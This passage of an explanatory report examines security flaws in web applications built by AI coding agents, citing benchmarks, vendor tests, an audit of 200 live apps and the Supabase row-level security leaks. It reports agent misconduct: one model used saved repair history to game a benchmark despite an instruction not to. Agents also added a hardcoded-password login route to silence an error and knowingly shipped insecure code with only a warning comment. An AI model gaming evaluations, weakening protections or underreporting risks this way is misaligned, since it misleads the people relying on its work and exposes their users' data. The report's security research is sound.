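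These agents had instructions to follow security best practices, which many owners wouldn't think to give. The scores also depend on stopping the agents from cheating. Each project's saved history contained the original repair, and Compagna found that Opus 4.6, running in SWE-agent, had used that history on 163 of 200 tasks despite an instruction not to. Endor Labs now excludes such solutions and those a model clearly recalled from training. Wu and colleagues deleted the history before their agents started.

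Fable 5.1 passed the functional tests on 156 tasks, and 67 of those solutions also passed the security tests. A project's ordinary tests don't show which 67, so a reviewer has to read all 156. Haynes estimates that the review would cost about $7,800, assuming half an hour per solution at $100 an hour, compared with $672 for running the model. Endor Labs sells tools for this kind of work, but the same calculation applies to anyone who pays reviewers by the hour.

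### Building an application and then attacking it

Benchmarks have the agent work at the exact point in the code where a flaw once occurred. Three security companies instead had agents build applications and then searched them for anything an attacker could use. All three sell security testing and used their own products in the search, so they had a commercial reason to find many flaws. They did not run the same search on applications that people had built.

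#### Tenzai

Tenzai, which makes an AI hacking agent, asked Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Replit and Devin to build the same three applications from identical prompts. The 15 applications contained 69 vulnerabilities, according to SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested*. The blog xhack-net dates the tests to December 2025 and reports 13 to 16 flaws per agent, a difference too small to recommend one over another. Tenzai researcher Ori David said there was no winner, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI's Coding Tools Produce Websites with Security Flaws*.

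None of the 15 applications had an exploitable SQL injection or cross-site scripting flaw, two of the best-known web vulnerabilities. In SQL injection, a visitor types part of a database command into a form and the database runs it. In cross-site scripting, a visitor saves a small program in a text field, which then runs in the browser of anyone who views that text.

Tenzai's researchers explain the good result in a talk summary for AppSec Day Israel (2026). The agents sent user input to the database separately from the command, using placeholders like the question mark in the clinic's code above. They often failed to clean text that users typed, but the front-end frameworks displayed it as plain text by default. Where a tool offers a standard protection, agents generally use it. The clinic's faulty function is safe from SQL injection for this reason, but it still shows Ana's appointment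 to Ben.

This seems to contradict Wu and colleagues, whose agents produced working and secure code in only 19.4% of attempts at tasks involving SQL injection. The results probably differ because most database commands in a new application are simple ones that the standard protection covers, while Wu and colleagues' eight SQL injection cases come from places where a developer had already failed to apply it. At the smaller sizes, their agents also had to fit the code into the surrounding project. Tenzai's result should be more relevant to an owner starting from nothing.

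The agents did worse on other flaws. One application had a feature that fetches an address supplied by the user, and all five agents' versions let an outsider make the server contact any address. This is consistent with the 2.4% joint rate for the same flaw in Wu and colleagues' tests. Four of the five agents allowed shop orders for negative quantities and three allowed negative prices, neither of which the prompts had ruled out. Holmes and McLaughlin report that Tenzai's researchers could trick some of the websites into sending money to an attacker.

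Agents also left out protections that nobody had requested. Almost none of the applications limited login attempts, so an attacker could keep guessing passwords. The applications also lacked protection against cross-site request forgery, in which another website makes a logged-in patient's browser send a request to the clinic.

One of Tenzai's results suggests that writing the policy down won't always be enough. The prompts gave clear, detailed guidance on access rules, and the agents handled simple rules fairly well but struggled as the rules became more complex. The clinic's ownership check was missing because nobody had stated the policy, but agents can also get a stated rule wrong if it is as complex as "receptionists may move any appointment, but only the treating doctor may read the notes, except when a colleague is covering".

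Tenzai combined several scanning tools with its own agent, and people verified every finding, so the individual flaws are credible. The researchers' summary lists 70 flaws rather than 69, a difference too small to matter. The models tested are now a year old.

#### DryRun

DryRun Security, which sells automated code review, found that security flaws accumulated as AI agents built software. It asked Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to build two applications, one feature at a time. One tracked children's allergies and family contacts, and the other was a multiplayer racing game with high scores. The prompts gave no security guidance.

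Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* (2026) reports that 26 of the 30 batches of changes contained at least one vulnerability, and that DryRun's scans found 143 issues in all. The final scans listed 53 issues across the six finished applications, and the allergy tracker's starting code had nine before any agent changed it. An owner would inherit only the flaws in the finished version, so 143 overstates the problem, and the 26 of 30 figure applies to the changes rather than the finished product.

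All three agents produced broken access control in both applications, mostly by letting the server accept sensitive or destructive requests without a login. In the game, the server accepted whatever score the player's browser reported. This is the same mistake as accepting a message from Ana's browser as proof that she paid.

Every codebase contained a component for limiting repeated requests, but no agent connected it, so it did nothing. The agents also wrote a proper login check for ordinary requests to the game but left it off the separate connection that stays open during play. A reviewer who searched the code for a login check would find one, and an owner who asked an agent whether the game had one would be told yes. Finding the gap requires following each request to see whether it reaches the check.

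The riskiest step for all three agents was adding player logins and saved games. Most of the serious flaws in the finished games came from design choices the agents made then, and later features built on those choices. A clinic's owner would reach that step early, since patients need accounts to manage their bookings.

#### Xint

In 2026, Xint, an automated attack-testing service from the security company Theori, reported 434 flaws in applications that AI had written or modified. According to Xint's *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code*, its testers confirmed that each flaw was exploitable. Some of the applications were new, built from either a detailed specification or a one-line request. The other was Gnuboard7, an established web application that Xint moved to a modern framework and then asked an AI to make more secure. SecurityWeek's *Vibe-Coded Apps Riddled With Exploitable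 Security Flaws* reports 196 of the flaws in the new applications and 238 in Gnuboard7.

The most common type, with 93 flaws, was a missing limit on how much work a visitor can make the server do. Xint notes that this usually causes a huge bill or a crashed server, not data theft. Authorization flaws, including missing ownership checks, came second with 88. Of the 23 most serious flaws, 11 were passwords or keys written into the code or left at a default value. Injection was rare, as in Tenzai's tests. Xint had expected to find more injection flaws and more missing ownership checks. Because Xint sells vulnerability testing, it gains little from reporting that agents have improved, so these two results are more convincing than the total number of flaws.

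Authorization flaws made up 11% of the flaws in the new, smaller applications and 28% in the larger Gnuboard7. Size may not explain the difference, because Gnuboard7 also began as older code written by people, and a larger share of all flaws doesn't necessarily mean a higher chance of making one. Still, larger applications can be expected to have more gaps, because every type of request that touches somebody's record needs its own ownership check, unless the database enforces the rule for all of them. As with the clinic's 20 features, the chance of at least one failure rises with the number of opportunities. If an agent forgot the check in 2% of cases, independently each time, an application with 10 such requests would have at least one gap about 18% of the time, and one with 100 would have at least one about 87% of the time.

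## Security flaws in applications already in use

Deng and colleagues examined 200 applications that people had built with AI agents and put online, and found at least one exploitable flaw in 182 of them (91%). A healthcare provider's application exposed a large amount of customer information because it didn't properly check who was requesting it, and another flaw let an outsider run commands on the server and take full control of it.

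The people who made these applications chose their own requests, tools and launch dates, which no benchmark or commissioned build reproduces. The results are therefore closer to what the clinic's owner could expect, but their causes are harder to identify.

### From 74,800 projects to 200 live applications

To find vibe-coded applications, Deng and colleagues searched GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, for traces that AI tools leave behind. Claude Code keeps a settings folder called `.claude` in each project, and Lovable writes its name in a hidden author field on the page. The search returned 74,800 projects.

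The researchers then removed tutorials, extremely large collections, and projects with almost no documentation, fewer than 500 lines of code or fewer than ten commits. Of the 38,078 projects left, 9,041 met their definition of vibe-coded. They set the threshold for AI-written commits and lines at 90% because projects below that still contained a meaningful amount of human-written logic.

The 9,041 included 8,695 web applications, of which 984 had a working public address. The 200 audited applications are a random sample of those 984.

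Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.3-Codex in GitHub Copilot each audited every application twice, with a different set of security instructions each time. The four audits often described the same flaw in different words, and many of the reported flaws weren't real, so most of the work was narrowing the list.

| Stage | Reports left |
|---|---|
| Four audits of each application | 11,150 |
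| After merging duplicates and dropping flaws that AI had not introduced | 2,125 |
| After an agent traced each flaw and tried a harmless attack on the live site | 1,287 |
| After two researchers each confirmed the flaw | 1,186 |

In the last step, two of the researchers separately read the code and checked the live site, and a flaw counted only if both judged it exploitable. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

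The audits seem to have missed little. Two outside specialists reviewed 20 of the projects without seeing the reports and found nothing new. Because they reviewed only 20, up to about 15% of all the audited projects could still have flaws that the audits missed. The same method found 95.7% of the known flaws in Juice Shop, a web shop deliberately built with flaws for practice.

Chance alone could put the 91% anywhere between about 86% and 94%, but the choice of applications matters more. The sample covers only open-source projects with traces of Claude Code or Lovable, though the share of applications with flaws was similarly high in both groups. A working address also doesn't show that anybody uses an application, and one with no visitors counts as much as the healthcare platform.

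The 91% includes applications with only one minor flaw, but most of the flaws were serious. Deng and colleagues rated 18.5% of them critical, 47.3% high and only 9.4% low. The typical application with any flaw had six.

Larger applications had more flaws. Those with up to 5,000 lines of code averaged about two, while those with more than 20,000 averaged 12. But flaws per 1,000 lines fell from 0.85 to 0.22 over the same range, possibly because much of the extra code in a large project is pages and layout, which offer fewer chances for a security mistake.

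The categories in the next table come from OWASP, an organisation that publishes a widely used list of web security risks.

| Type of flaw | Flaws | Applications affected |
|---|---|---|
| Broken access control | 339 | 64.0% |
| Injection | 199 | 54.0% |
| Authentication failures | 176 | 51.5% |
| Cryptographic failures, such as unprotected secrets | 112 | 36.5% |
| Security misconfiguration | 108 | 36.5% |
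| Supply chain failures, such as unsafe components | 73 | 28.0% |
| Four other types | 179 | 6.0% to 28.5% |

Broken access control is the most common type of flaw and one of the most serious, with 79% of cases rated high or critical. About three quarters of the cases were in back-end code, where a visitor would not see them on the pages.

### Eight ways the flaws got in

Deng and colleagues also worked out how each flaw came about. Two researchers separately read the faulty code, the commits that produced it and any nearby comments, and wrote a short label for the cause. They then merged their labels into eight groups.

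| How the flaw arose | Flaws | Share of all flaws | Rated high or critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code broke a security rule that nobody had stated | 658 | 55.5% | 58% |
| A shortcut for a demonstration became the design | 174 | 14.7% | 79% |
| A protection reached only some of the places that needed it | 110 | 9.3% | 66% |
| Repairing a visible fault weakened a protection | 100 | 8.4% | 77% |
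| The agent left a security step to the user | 72 | 6.1% | 67% |
| A task marked for later never got done | 50 | 4.2% | 90% |
| The code relied on something that does not exist | 13 | 1.1% | 62% |
| The instructions themselves were unsafe | 9 | 0.8% | 100% |

#### Rules nobody stated

More than half of the flaws came from breaking a rule that is necessary for safety but wasn't mentioned in the user's request. Deng and colleagues give the examples of scrambling passwords before storing them, checking input before passing it to a sensitive command, and enforcing access on the server. In one application, the code wrote a reply from another service straight into the page, which allowed cross-site scripting. Safe code first converts the characters that browsers treat as instructions into plain text. The page looks the same either way when the replies are ordinary, so the owner would have no reason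 to complain.

This group covers more than unstated policies like the clinic's. Every application should scramble its passwords, so an agent doesn't need the owner's instructions to do that, but only the clinic can decide whether receptionists may see the reason for Ana's visit. Deng and colleagues do not separate these two kinds of flaw, so the 55.5% isn't the share that only an owner's decision could have prevented.

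The label also involves some guesswork, because the researchers had the code and its history but usually not the conversation between user and agent. They say they could recognise an unsafe instruction only when it survived in the project's files or comments, which explains why that group has only nine flaws. Some of the 658 may be cases where the user mentioned the rule and the agent ignored it, or where the user asked for the unsafe version.

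#### Demonstration shortcuts

Shortcuts are reasonable in a demonstration, because it has no real users or data to protect. In 174 cases, an application went live with one still in its design. One application let people connect their accounts on another service, and it kept the access tokens for those accounts in the browser. Its code "encrypted" them first, roughly like this:

```javascript
encrypt(text) {
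  return btoa(text)   // Base64, for the demo
}
```

Base64 rewrites text in a different alphabet without a key, so it isn't encryption. "Ana" becomes "QW5h", and any browser can convert it back. The function does what the page needs, and its name would reassure someone who skimmed the code.

Vibe coding doesn't require anyone to revisit such a decision. A company that hires developers usually has some review before launch, when somebody may ask what encryption the application uses. An owner who vibe codes an application and likes the demonstration can publish it without that review.

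Fifty of the flaws were unfinished tasks marked in the code for later, such as the missing password check described earlier, and 90% of these were high or critical severity. They are probably the easiest flaws to find, since a search for "TODO" would turn up many of them.

#### Repairs that removed a protection

Another 100 flaws came from fixes to other problems. In one project, an error from Supabase, the ready-made back end, stopped people from logging in. The agent got around it by adding a second login route with a fixed username and password written in the code. Anyone who read the code could then log in, and all the code in this sample is public. Other fixes loosened the rules on which websites may send requests to the server.

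This is to be expected from the way vibe coding handles errors. The user pastes in an error message, the agent changes something, and the repair counts as a success if the message disappears. Protections also cause many of the visible errors, as when applications in *Vibe Code Bench* blocked actions they should have allowed. An owner who reports such an error is asking the agent to loosen a rule, and the quickest way to resolve the complaint is to remove the rule entirely.

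#### Protections that cover only part of the application

In 110 cases, the application had the right protection but didn't use it everywhere. One project added a check that callers had a valid key, then applied it only to its new routes (the addresses that accept requests):

```javascript
app.use('/api/v1', validateApiKey, v1Router)   // new routes: key required
app.post('/whisper-transcribe', handler)       // older route: no key needed
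```

Eleven older routes stayed open, like the unguarded game connection in DryRun's tests. Agents also sometimes add a new route without a check that every older route has.

The three remaining groups are smaller. Some flaws arose because the agent relied on the user to do something the user had never heard of. One application saved backups of its database as files, which the agent assumed the user would keep out of the public code. The user published them, along with customers' names, email addresses and scrambled passwords. Other flaws arose because the code relied on something that didn't exist. These mistakes survived because they didn't visibly break the application, which would have prompted a repair. One program called a nonexistent encryption function, and its error handling let it keep storing secrets without effective encryption. Finally, one project's instruction file included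 an instruction to hide a paid-for OpenAI key with a simple letter-shifting cipher so that the key could go into the public code, and the agent followed it.

These applications predate the strongest current models, but newer models can make the same mistakes. When Deng and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Terra redo 70 of the jobs, it repeated the original flaw in 25.7% of runs.

### Row-level security and CVE-2025-48757

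In the clinic's application, Ana's browser requests data from the back end, which queries the database. In many applications built with Lovable, the browser queries a Supabase database directly, so the database itself has to control which rows it returns.

Every visitor's browser sends the same key with these queries. The key is public by design and identifies the project, not the person. Logged-in visitors also send a personal token. Only the database's row-level security rules therefore protect the data.

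Suppose the clinic's site works this way and its appointments table has no such rules. The calendar page asks the database for the start times on 14 May. Without a password, Ben uses only his browser's developer tools to copy that request and change it to ask for every column of every row. The database sends him all the clinic's appointments, with the names and the reasons for the visits.

Two commands would stop this. They follow a pattern from Pluto Security's *CVE-2025–48757*, here with the clinic's table:

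```sql
ALTER TABLE appointments ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY read_own ON appointments
  FOR SELECT USING (patient_id = auth.uid());
```

The first command turns on the protection, so the database blocks visitors from any row that no rule lets them access. The second lets logged-in patients read the rows that carry their own identifier. Booking, changing and cancelling appointments need separate rules, as does access for receptionists.

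These commands also break the calendar. Ben's browser can no longer read Ana's appointment, so the page shows 10:00 as free. The quick repair is to replace the condition in brackets with `true`, which makes the calendar work but lets everybody read every row again, despite the row-level security rule. The proper repair is a separate list of the times already taken, without names. An agent would have to understand why the calendar needs this list before writing it.

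In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) describes finding real applications without these rules. On 20 March 2025 he changed one request on Linkable, a site built with Lovable that turns LinkedIn profiles into web pages, and received the whole table of users, including about 500 email addresses. He and a colleague then wrote a script to visit the home pages of 1,645 projects in Lovable's public showcase. The script changed each request a page made to ask for all the data. At least one changed request succeeded in 170 projects (10.3%), and 303 succeeded in total. The exposed data included phone numbers, payment details and keys for other services.

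The script looked only at home pages and never logged in, so it would have missed tables that an application uses only on other pages or after login. But an automatic test can also count tables that are meant to be public, such as a shop's list of products. Deng and colleagues found broken access control in 64% of applications, but they had the source code and looked for every kind of access flaw, so the two rates don't conflict.

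Palmer could also write to the database. When he went back to Linkable in May, the site had rules for logged-in users. But when he deleted the part of the request that identified him, the database treated him as an anonymous visitor and let him do anything. He added a row for himself with the payment status "paid" and so avoided the Stripe payment. The same method would give Ben a confirmed appointment on the clinic's site without the $20 deposit.

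Palmer worked at Replit, one of Lovable's competitors, when he published this, but there is independent support for it. He reports that an engineer at Palantir, a software company, publicly demonstrated the same weakness on 14 April by extracting home addresses and the amounts of people's debts. The flaw is also listed in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-48757, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10.

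In April 2025 Lovable added a security scan. According to Palmer, it checked whether a table had a rule but not whether the rule was right. The clinic's `true` rule would therefore pass.

According to NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw, Lovable disputes the entry on the grounds that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting the data in their own application. That puts the risk on customers who may never have heard of row-level security. Palmer thinks the tool should be safe by default, and it is hard to see how the clinic's owner could accept a risk that nobody had explained to her.

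### Moltbook

The same weakness turned up in January 2026 in a much better-known application, Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post messages and people mostly watch. Its founder said he had not written any of the code. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud-security company Wiz, reports that researchers browsing the site like ordinary visitors found the Supabase key in its page code within minutes. The key would have been harmless if the database had row-level security rules, but it had none. Anyone could read about 4.75 million records, including 1.5 million agents' access tokens and 4,060 private conversations. Some of those conversations contained keys for other companies' services, so the leak reached beyond Moltbook.

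Anyone with an agent's token could take over that agent's account, and Wiz also edited a post on the live site without logging in.

The founder's team fixed this in four rounds. Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 on 31 January, and by 23:29 the team had secured three tables. They secured four more soon after midnight. Wiz then found that strangers could still change posts. After the team fixed that, Wiz found another exposed table, with more than 29,000 email addresses of people who had signed up for early access. The team made the last fix at 01:00, just under three hours after the report.

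An owner who fixes tables one by one depends on somebody finding the next unprotected one. The clinic's owner would do better to switch on row-level security for every table at once and add rules until the application works again, because a forgotten table would then be closed to visitors instead of open. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the same principle in 1975.

Reports like these are good evidence of how a flaw works and how bad it can be, because the discoverers performed the attacks and recorded the results. In Moltbook's case, a second researcher found the same problem independently. The reports don't show how common such flaws are, since Wiz looked at Moltbook because it was suddenly famous, and researchers rarely publish reports about applications with sound rules. They also don't show how much harm followed. Both discoverers were researchers who reported what they found, but somebody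 else may have read the same tables without telling anyone.

### Counting the flaws in public catalogues

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* lists 78 known vulnerabilities that AI-written code introduced, 43 of them critical or high severity. The count covers 1 May 2025 to 24 March 2026 and is based on 46,831 published security warnings.

Georgia Tech SSLab's *About Vibe Security Radar* explains how the tracker works backwards from fixes. When a project publishes a fix, the tracker finds the earlier commit that introduced the changed lines and searches it for a signature such as "co-authored by Claude". If it finds one, an AI model reads both commits and judges whether the earlier one caused the flaw. This removes cases where the coding agent had only edited the same file.

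The tracker's figure of 78 out of 46,831, or about 0.2%, understates AI's share of flaws, because only 24% of the warnings come with a fix that the tracker can follow and many AI tools leave no signature. The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* quotes Hanqing Zhao, a researcher on the project, who calls the count a lower bound and estimates that the true total is five to ten times higher. He gives the example of OpenClaw, an AI assistant program that seems to be largely vibe-coded. It has more than 300 security warnings, but the tracker can confirm AI's part in only about 20 because most of the signatures are gone.

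Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that the number of vulnerabilities linked to AI-generated code rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and 35 in March. This could mean that AI tools were writing worse code, but it could equally mean that they were writing more code, that they were leaving signatures in more of it, or that more people were looking for flaws. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* notes that Claude Code and Copilot account for most cases partly because they leave the clearest signatures, so the count doesn't reliably rank the tools by security.

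The tracker also covers a different kind of software from the clinic's. Five of the ten most recent entries concern OpenClaw, and the others are mostly programs and components that people download and run themselves. A single clinic's booking site would rarely get a catalogue entry, since no one else has a copy to repair. For sites like that, the audit of 200 applications is much better evidence.

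### Logins that work and still let strangers in

The audit seems to contradict two earlier results. The first is that authentication had the highest pass rate in Chauhan and colleagues' tests of copied business products, at 79% of checks. In the audit, 51.5% of the live applications had an authentication flaw.

The two figures differ partly because one counts checks and the other counts applications with at least one flaw. If each application had five features that depend on authentication, and an agent got each one right 87% of the time, independently of the others, about half of the applications would have a flaw (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50).

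The rest comes from what a tester tries. Functional tests mostly check that the right person can log in, and perhaps that the login page rejects a wrong password. They don't check for other ways in, like the extra route with a fixed password. The normal login in that project may have worked perfectly after that route was added.

Of the 176 authentication flaws, 79 were in front-end code. For example, a page might check whether a visitor has logged in and, if not, show the login form. This check runs on the visitor's device, so the visitor can skip it and send the request straight to the server. If the server doesn't check as well, it sends the data. A tester who hasn't logged in sees the form and concludes that the page is safe.

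Chauhan and colleagues also gave their agents a detailed specification of the server's messages, whereas the owner of a live application may only have asked an agent to "add a login". So a good functional score for logins is believable, but it is little evidence that a stranger can't bypass them.

### Injection flaws in live applications but not in commissioned ones

The results for injection flaws contradict each other more sharply. Tenzai found no exploitable SQL injection or cross-site scripting in 15 commissioned applications, and injection was also rare in Xint's tests, yet 54% of the live applications had at least one injection flaw. Luck is a very unlikely explanation, because if each of Tenzai's applications had independently had a 54% chance of such a flaw, the chance of finding none in 15 would be about one in 100,000.

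The results differ partly because the categories differ. Tenzai's clean result covers two kinds of injection, while the OWASP category includes any case where software treats untrusted input as instructions, including commands to the server's operating system. Deng and colleagues report 95 injection flaws in the front end and 102 in the back end but don't break them down by kind, so it isn't possible to say how many Tenzai would have counted.

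The way the code handles data probably matters more. The code from Tenzai's agents was safe largely because their tools protected it, which works as long as the code handles data in the usual way. One application instead wrote another service's reply straight into the page, where no framework could protect it. An application whose owner spends a week adding unusual features will have more unprotected code like this than a test application built from one prompt.

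The live applications also went through many more changes. Nearly two thirds of the projects in the wider collection had at least 25 commits, and any commit could have introduced a flaw or removed a safeguard. Some of the applications will also have been built before Tenzai's tests, with weaker agents.

The explanation that best fits both results is that agents handle routine database queries and ordinary page text safely, but become unreliable when an application does something less standard with its input. This hasn't been tested directly. A test would require sorting the 199 live flaws by kind and counting how many involved the standard tools.

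### Why there is no fair comparison with human-written code

None of this shows that people would have done better, because Deng and colleagues audited 200 AI-built applications and none written by people.

The paper prints OWASP's figures for web applications in general next to its own, with a warning. The audit's rate for broken access control is 64%, about 17 times OWASP's 3.74%. The two figures come from different kinds of software and different ways of searching, so the gap doesn't show that AI-built applications are 17 times worse. Four AI audits with access to the source code, followed by attacks on the live site, will turn up far more flaws than a routine scan. Nobody knows what share of human-built applications would turn out to have a flaw under the same testing, but it might well be most of them.

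The vulnerability tracker can't provide a comparison group either because, as Zhao points out, the warnings without an AI signature are not known to be human-written.

It is also unclear which people AI should be compared with. A professional developer given the same one-line request would ask questions, take longer and cost more. An amateur without AI would probably not have produced an application. The clinic's owner might be choosing between a vibe-coded site and a ready-made booking service, which would call for a very different test from a comparison of human and AI programmers. A study could still keep the description, budget and audit the same and vary only who writes the code, but none of the work described here does that for whole applications.

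In the absence of such a study, people often cite the figure that AI-written code has 2.74 times as many security flaws as human code. It comes from the *State of AI vs Human Code Generation Report*, published in December 2025 by CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI code review. CodeRabbit compared 470 open-source pull requests (proposed batches of changes to a project), of which 320 were written with AI help and 150 by people alone.

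The 2.74 figure applies only to cross-site scripting, one kind of security flaw. Patel (2025), in *The 2.74× Problem*, gives it correctly in the text, along with 1.91 for missing ownership checks and 1.88 for poor password handling, but the headline refers to nearly three times more "security flaws". Cynet's *How AI is changing CVE management* attributes 2.74 times more security vulnerabilities to the CodeRabbit report without mentioning cross-site scripting. The report's figure for security as a whole was 1.57, according to TechRadar's *AI-generated code contains more bugs and errors than human output*.

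Even the 1.57 ratio needs care. It is based on problems per pull request, so if the AI-assisted requests were longer, they would have had more problems for that reason alone. People may also use AI for different kinds of work than they do themselves. ITPro's *AI is creating more software flaws* reports that David Loker, CodeRabbit's director of AI, admitted that it was difficult to check who had written what. If some of the 150 "human" requests contained unacknowledged AI code, the real gap could be larger or smaller than the published one, depending on how good that code was.

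For the clinic's owner, 1.91 would be the most relevant of these figures, since a missing ownership check would let Ben read Ana's appointment. But it describes changes that developers proposed to existing open-source projects, where someone usually reviews them, and her application has no reviewer.

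## Whether better prompts, more testing and AI reviewers help

The clinic's owner has no reviewer, but she can reword her request, make the agent test more, or have another AI check the result. Researchers have tried each of these, mostly in experiments that change only one condition.

### Replaying 70 flaws

For each of 70 flaws from their audit of live applications, Deng and colleagues restored the project to its state before the flaw appeared, asked an agent for the same feature again, and checked by hand whether the flaw came back. The baseline used GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle of three models, in its default harness, with a short request of the kind a non-expert would write. Seven other settings each changed one thing from the baseline. No request mentioned the flaw. They did three runs per flaw in each setting, for a total of 1,680 runs.

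| Change from the baseline | Runs that reproduced the flaw (of 210) | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 25.7% |
| Request adds that the code should be ready for production | 23 | 11.0% |
| Harness includes a security-hardening skill | 25 | 11.9% |
| Request asks for well-structured code | 48 | 22.9% |
| Request asks the agent to review its changes | 50 | 23.8% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 55 | 26.2% |
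| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 83 | 39.5% |
| Request gives detailed technical instructions | 96 | 45.7% |

Mentioning production and using the security skill each more than halved the rate. Their results differ by only two runs, so neither is clearly better. Asking for well-structured code lowered the count by six runs, and asking for a review of the changes lowered it by four, but both differences could easily be chance. A general review probably does little because the feature works, so a reviewer who checks only that will find nothing wrong.

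Detailed technical instructions nearly doubled the rate. Deng and colleagues conclude from the records of the runs that the agent followed such instructions more literally and used less of its own judgement about security. They advise users not to supply technical details they don't fully understand. An owner who pastes forum advice into her request may do worse than one who writes a plain sentence.

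The two best settings helped with flaws that had different causes. Mentioning production cut flaws from unstated rules, such as checking input, from 16 of 66 runs to four. The security skill was good at extending a protection to every place that needed it, but it made no difference to tasks that the original code had marked for later, which still went wrong in six of 21 runs. The numbers for each cause are small, so they are only a rough guide to which setting helps with which cause.

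Even a rate of 11% leaves a lot of risk in a whole application. The typical flawed application in the audit had six flaws. If an application had six places where such flaws could occur, and each went wrong independently at the measured rate, it would have at least one flaw about 83% of the time with the baseline request and 50% of the time when the request mentioned production. The replay also checked only for the original flaw, so an agent that avoided it may have introduced another.

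In 90 of the 434 runs that reproduced a flaw (20.7%), the agent recognised the risk but delivered the insecure code anyway. It often left a warning, a code comment or a recommendation instead of fixing the flaw. The clinic's owner won't see a comment in code she doesn't read, and a warning helps only if she understands it and asks for a fix. Deng and colleagues suggest that the harness should stop an agent from finishing while such a risk is unresolved.

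### Asking for secure code

Wu and colleagues reran four models on all 450 tasks of the Last Secure Code Benchmark, adding one sentence to each prompt to ask for secure code free of plausible vulnerabilities.

| Model | Joint pass rate without the sentence | Joint pass rate with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

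The security reminder changed the share of working code by about three percentage points at most, so security improved with almost no loss of function. Three of the models could evidently write protections that they left out when the prompt didn't ask for them. With the reminder, they produced secure code for about half of the tasks on memory safety, file paths and imported data.

Information exposure and server-side request forgery stayed near the bottom. Asking an agent for secure code doesn't specify which fields a response should leave out or which addresses the server may fetch.

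In *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, Andročec (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 build six applications, including a blog, a shop and an administrator's dashboard, twice each from the same specification. For the second version, the prompt also included a section of general security requirements. The versions built with these requirements had 24 confirmed flaws in total, against 51 in the plain versions, and did better in all six pairs. All 13 critical and high-severity flaws were in the plain versions. The worst, a secret written into the code that let an attacker forge any user's login token, was found only in manual testing.

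The study is small, and the model built each version only once, with one person judging all the flaws. If the extra section made no difference and each pair were a coin toss, the secured versions would do better in all six pairs only once in 64 tries, so the section probably does help. How much it helps is much less certain, because two builds from the same description can differ a lot.

Andročec then repeated the design with 400 applications in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026). Claude Code and Codex each built applications from 100 specifications, with and without a fixed paragraph of security requirements in the prompt. Adding the paragraph cut the number of findings per application by about 35%, roughly equally for both tools. High-severity findings in the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54.

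Total high-severity findings nevertheless rose from 301 to 398, contradicting the earlier result that the secured versions had no serious flaws. The increase came from ready-made packages with known vulnerabilities. To meet the requirements, the agents installed about twice as many packages and often added login components to applications that had no users. The number of high-severity warnings per package did not rise.

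Among the JavaScript applications that needed packages for jobs such as storing passwords or sessions, the 12 that used only simpler equivalents had no high-severity package warnings, while the other 67 averaged 5.1 each. Asking for the simpler packages by name might therefore remove most of the side effect, but Andročec noticed the pattern afterwards and hasn't tested the remedy.

The larger study also counts flaws that scanners reported, without confirmation that an attacker could use them. Most of the improvement was in things a scanner can see from outside, such as missing security settings on pages and cookies. Earlier experiments had less success with reminders. Andročec notes that hints about the vulnerability didn't solve the problem in SusVibes, where agents add features to existing projects. He suggests that an instruction helps most when an agent is starting from scratch and choosing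 its defaults. That doesn't explain the gains on Wu and colleagues' benchmark, where many of the tasks involve existing projects. Newer models may respond better to reminders.

One line in Andročec's paragraph requires that users can act only on their own resources. This would stop Ben from reading Ana's appointment, but taken literally, it would also lock out the receptionists, as the simple ownership check did. A general security paragraph can supply a sensible default, but the clinic has to specify the exceptions.

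### Making the agent test its work

Models that used their browsers more scored higher on *Vibe Code Bench*, but that correlation doesn't show whether testing caused the higher scores. *From Runnable Code to Shippable Applications* (Liang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models with and without test-driven development, in which the tests exist before the code and the developer repairs the code until it passes.

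In their system, an AI tester opens the finished application in a browser and runs the tests one by one. When a test fails, the coding agent receives a report of what the tester did and where it got stuck. The agents in the comparison group received the same tests in writing, but no system ran them or reported failures. Any difference between the groups therefore comes from running the tests and acting on the results, not from a clearer description of the job.

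On 20 applications, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 67.8% without the system and 83.2% to 91.5% with it, depending on how tightly the system controlled testing. The score was highest when the system let the model choose when to test. MiniMax-M3 gained 16 to 22 points in a minimal harness and about 17 in OpenCode, a full-featured one.

Qwen3.5, the weakest of the three models by outside ratings, did not reliably improve when it did its own testing. Its scores changed by between −4.4 and +4.8 points. The Qwen tester often clicked on something that didn't exist and then reported a fault in the application, so the coding agent used its attempts to repair features that already worked. When Liang and colleagues kept Qwen as the programmer and made Sonnet the tester, failed tests dropped from 56% to 21%, the share of features the agent abandoned fell from 49% to 12%, and the application scores rose to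 7 to 9 points above the untested baseline. Only one of those three gains was clearly larger than chance would explain.

The size of the gains depends on a favourable setup, in which the tests that guided the repairs came from the same human-written list that produced the final score. The agents could therefore practise on what they would be scored on. An owner would see a similar benefit only with a complete list of what her application should do. When the system wrote its own tests from the request, they covered 89% of the human list. The gaps were mostly details that the request didn't spell out, such as confirmation messages, notifications and rules about order.

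All the tests describe something a user should be able to do and see, so even a perfect score would say little about security.

### AI testers without a list

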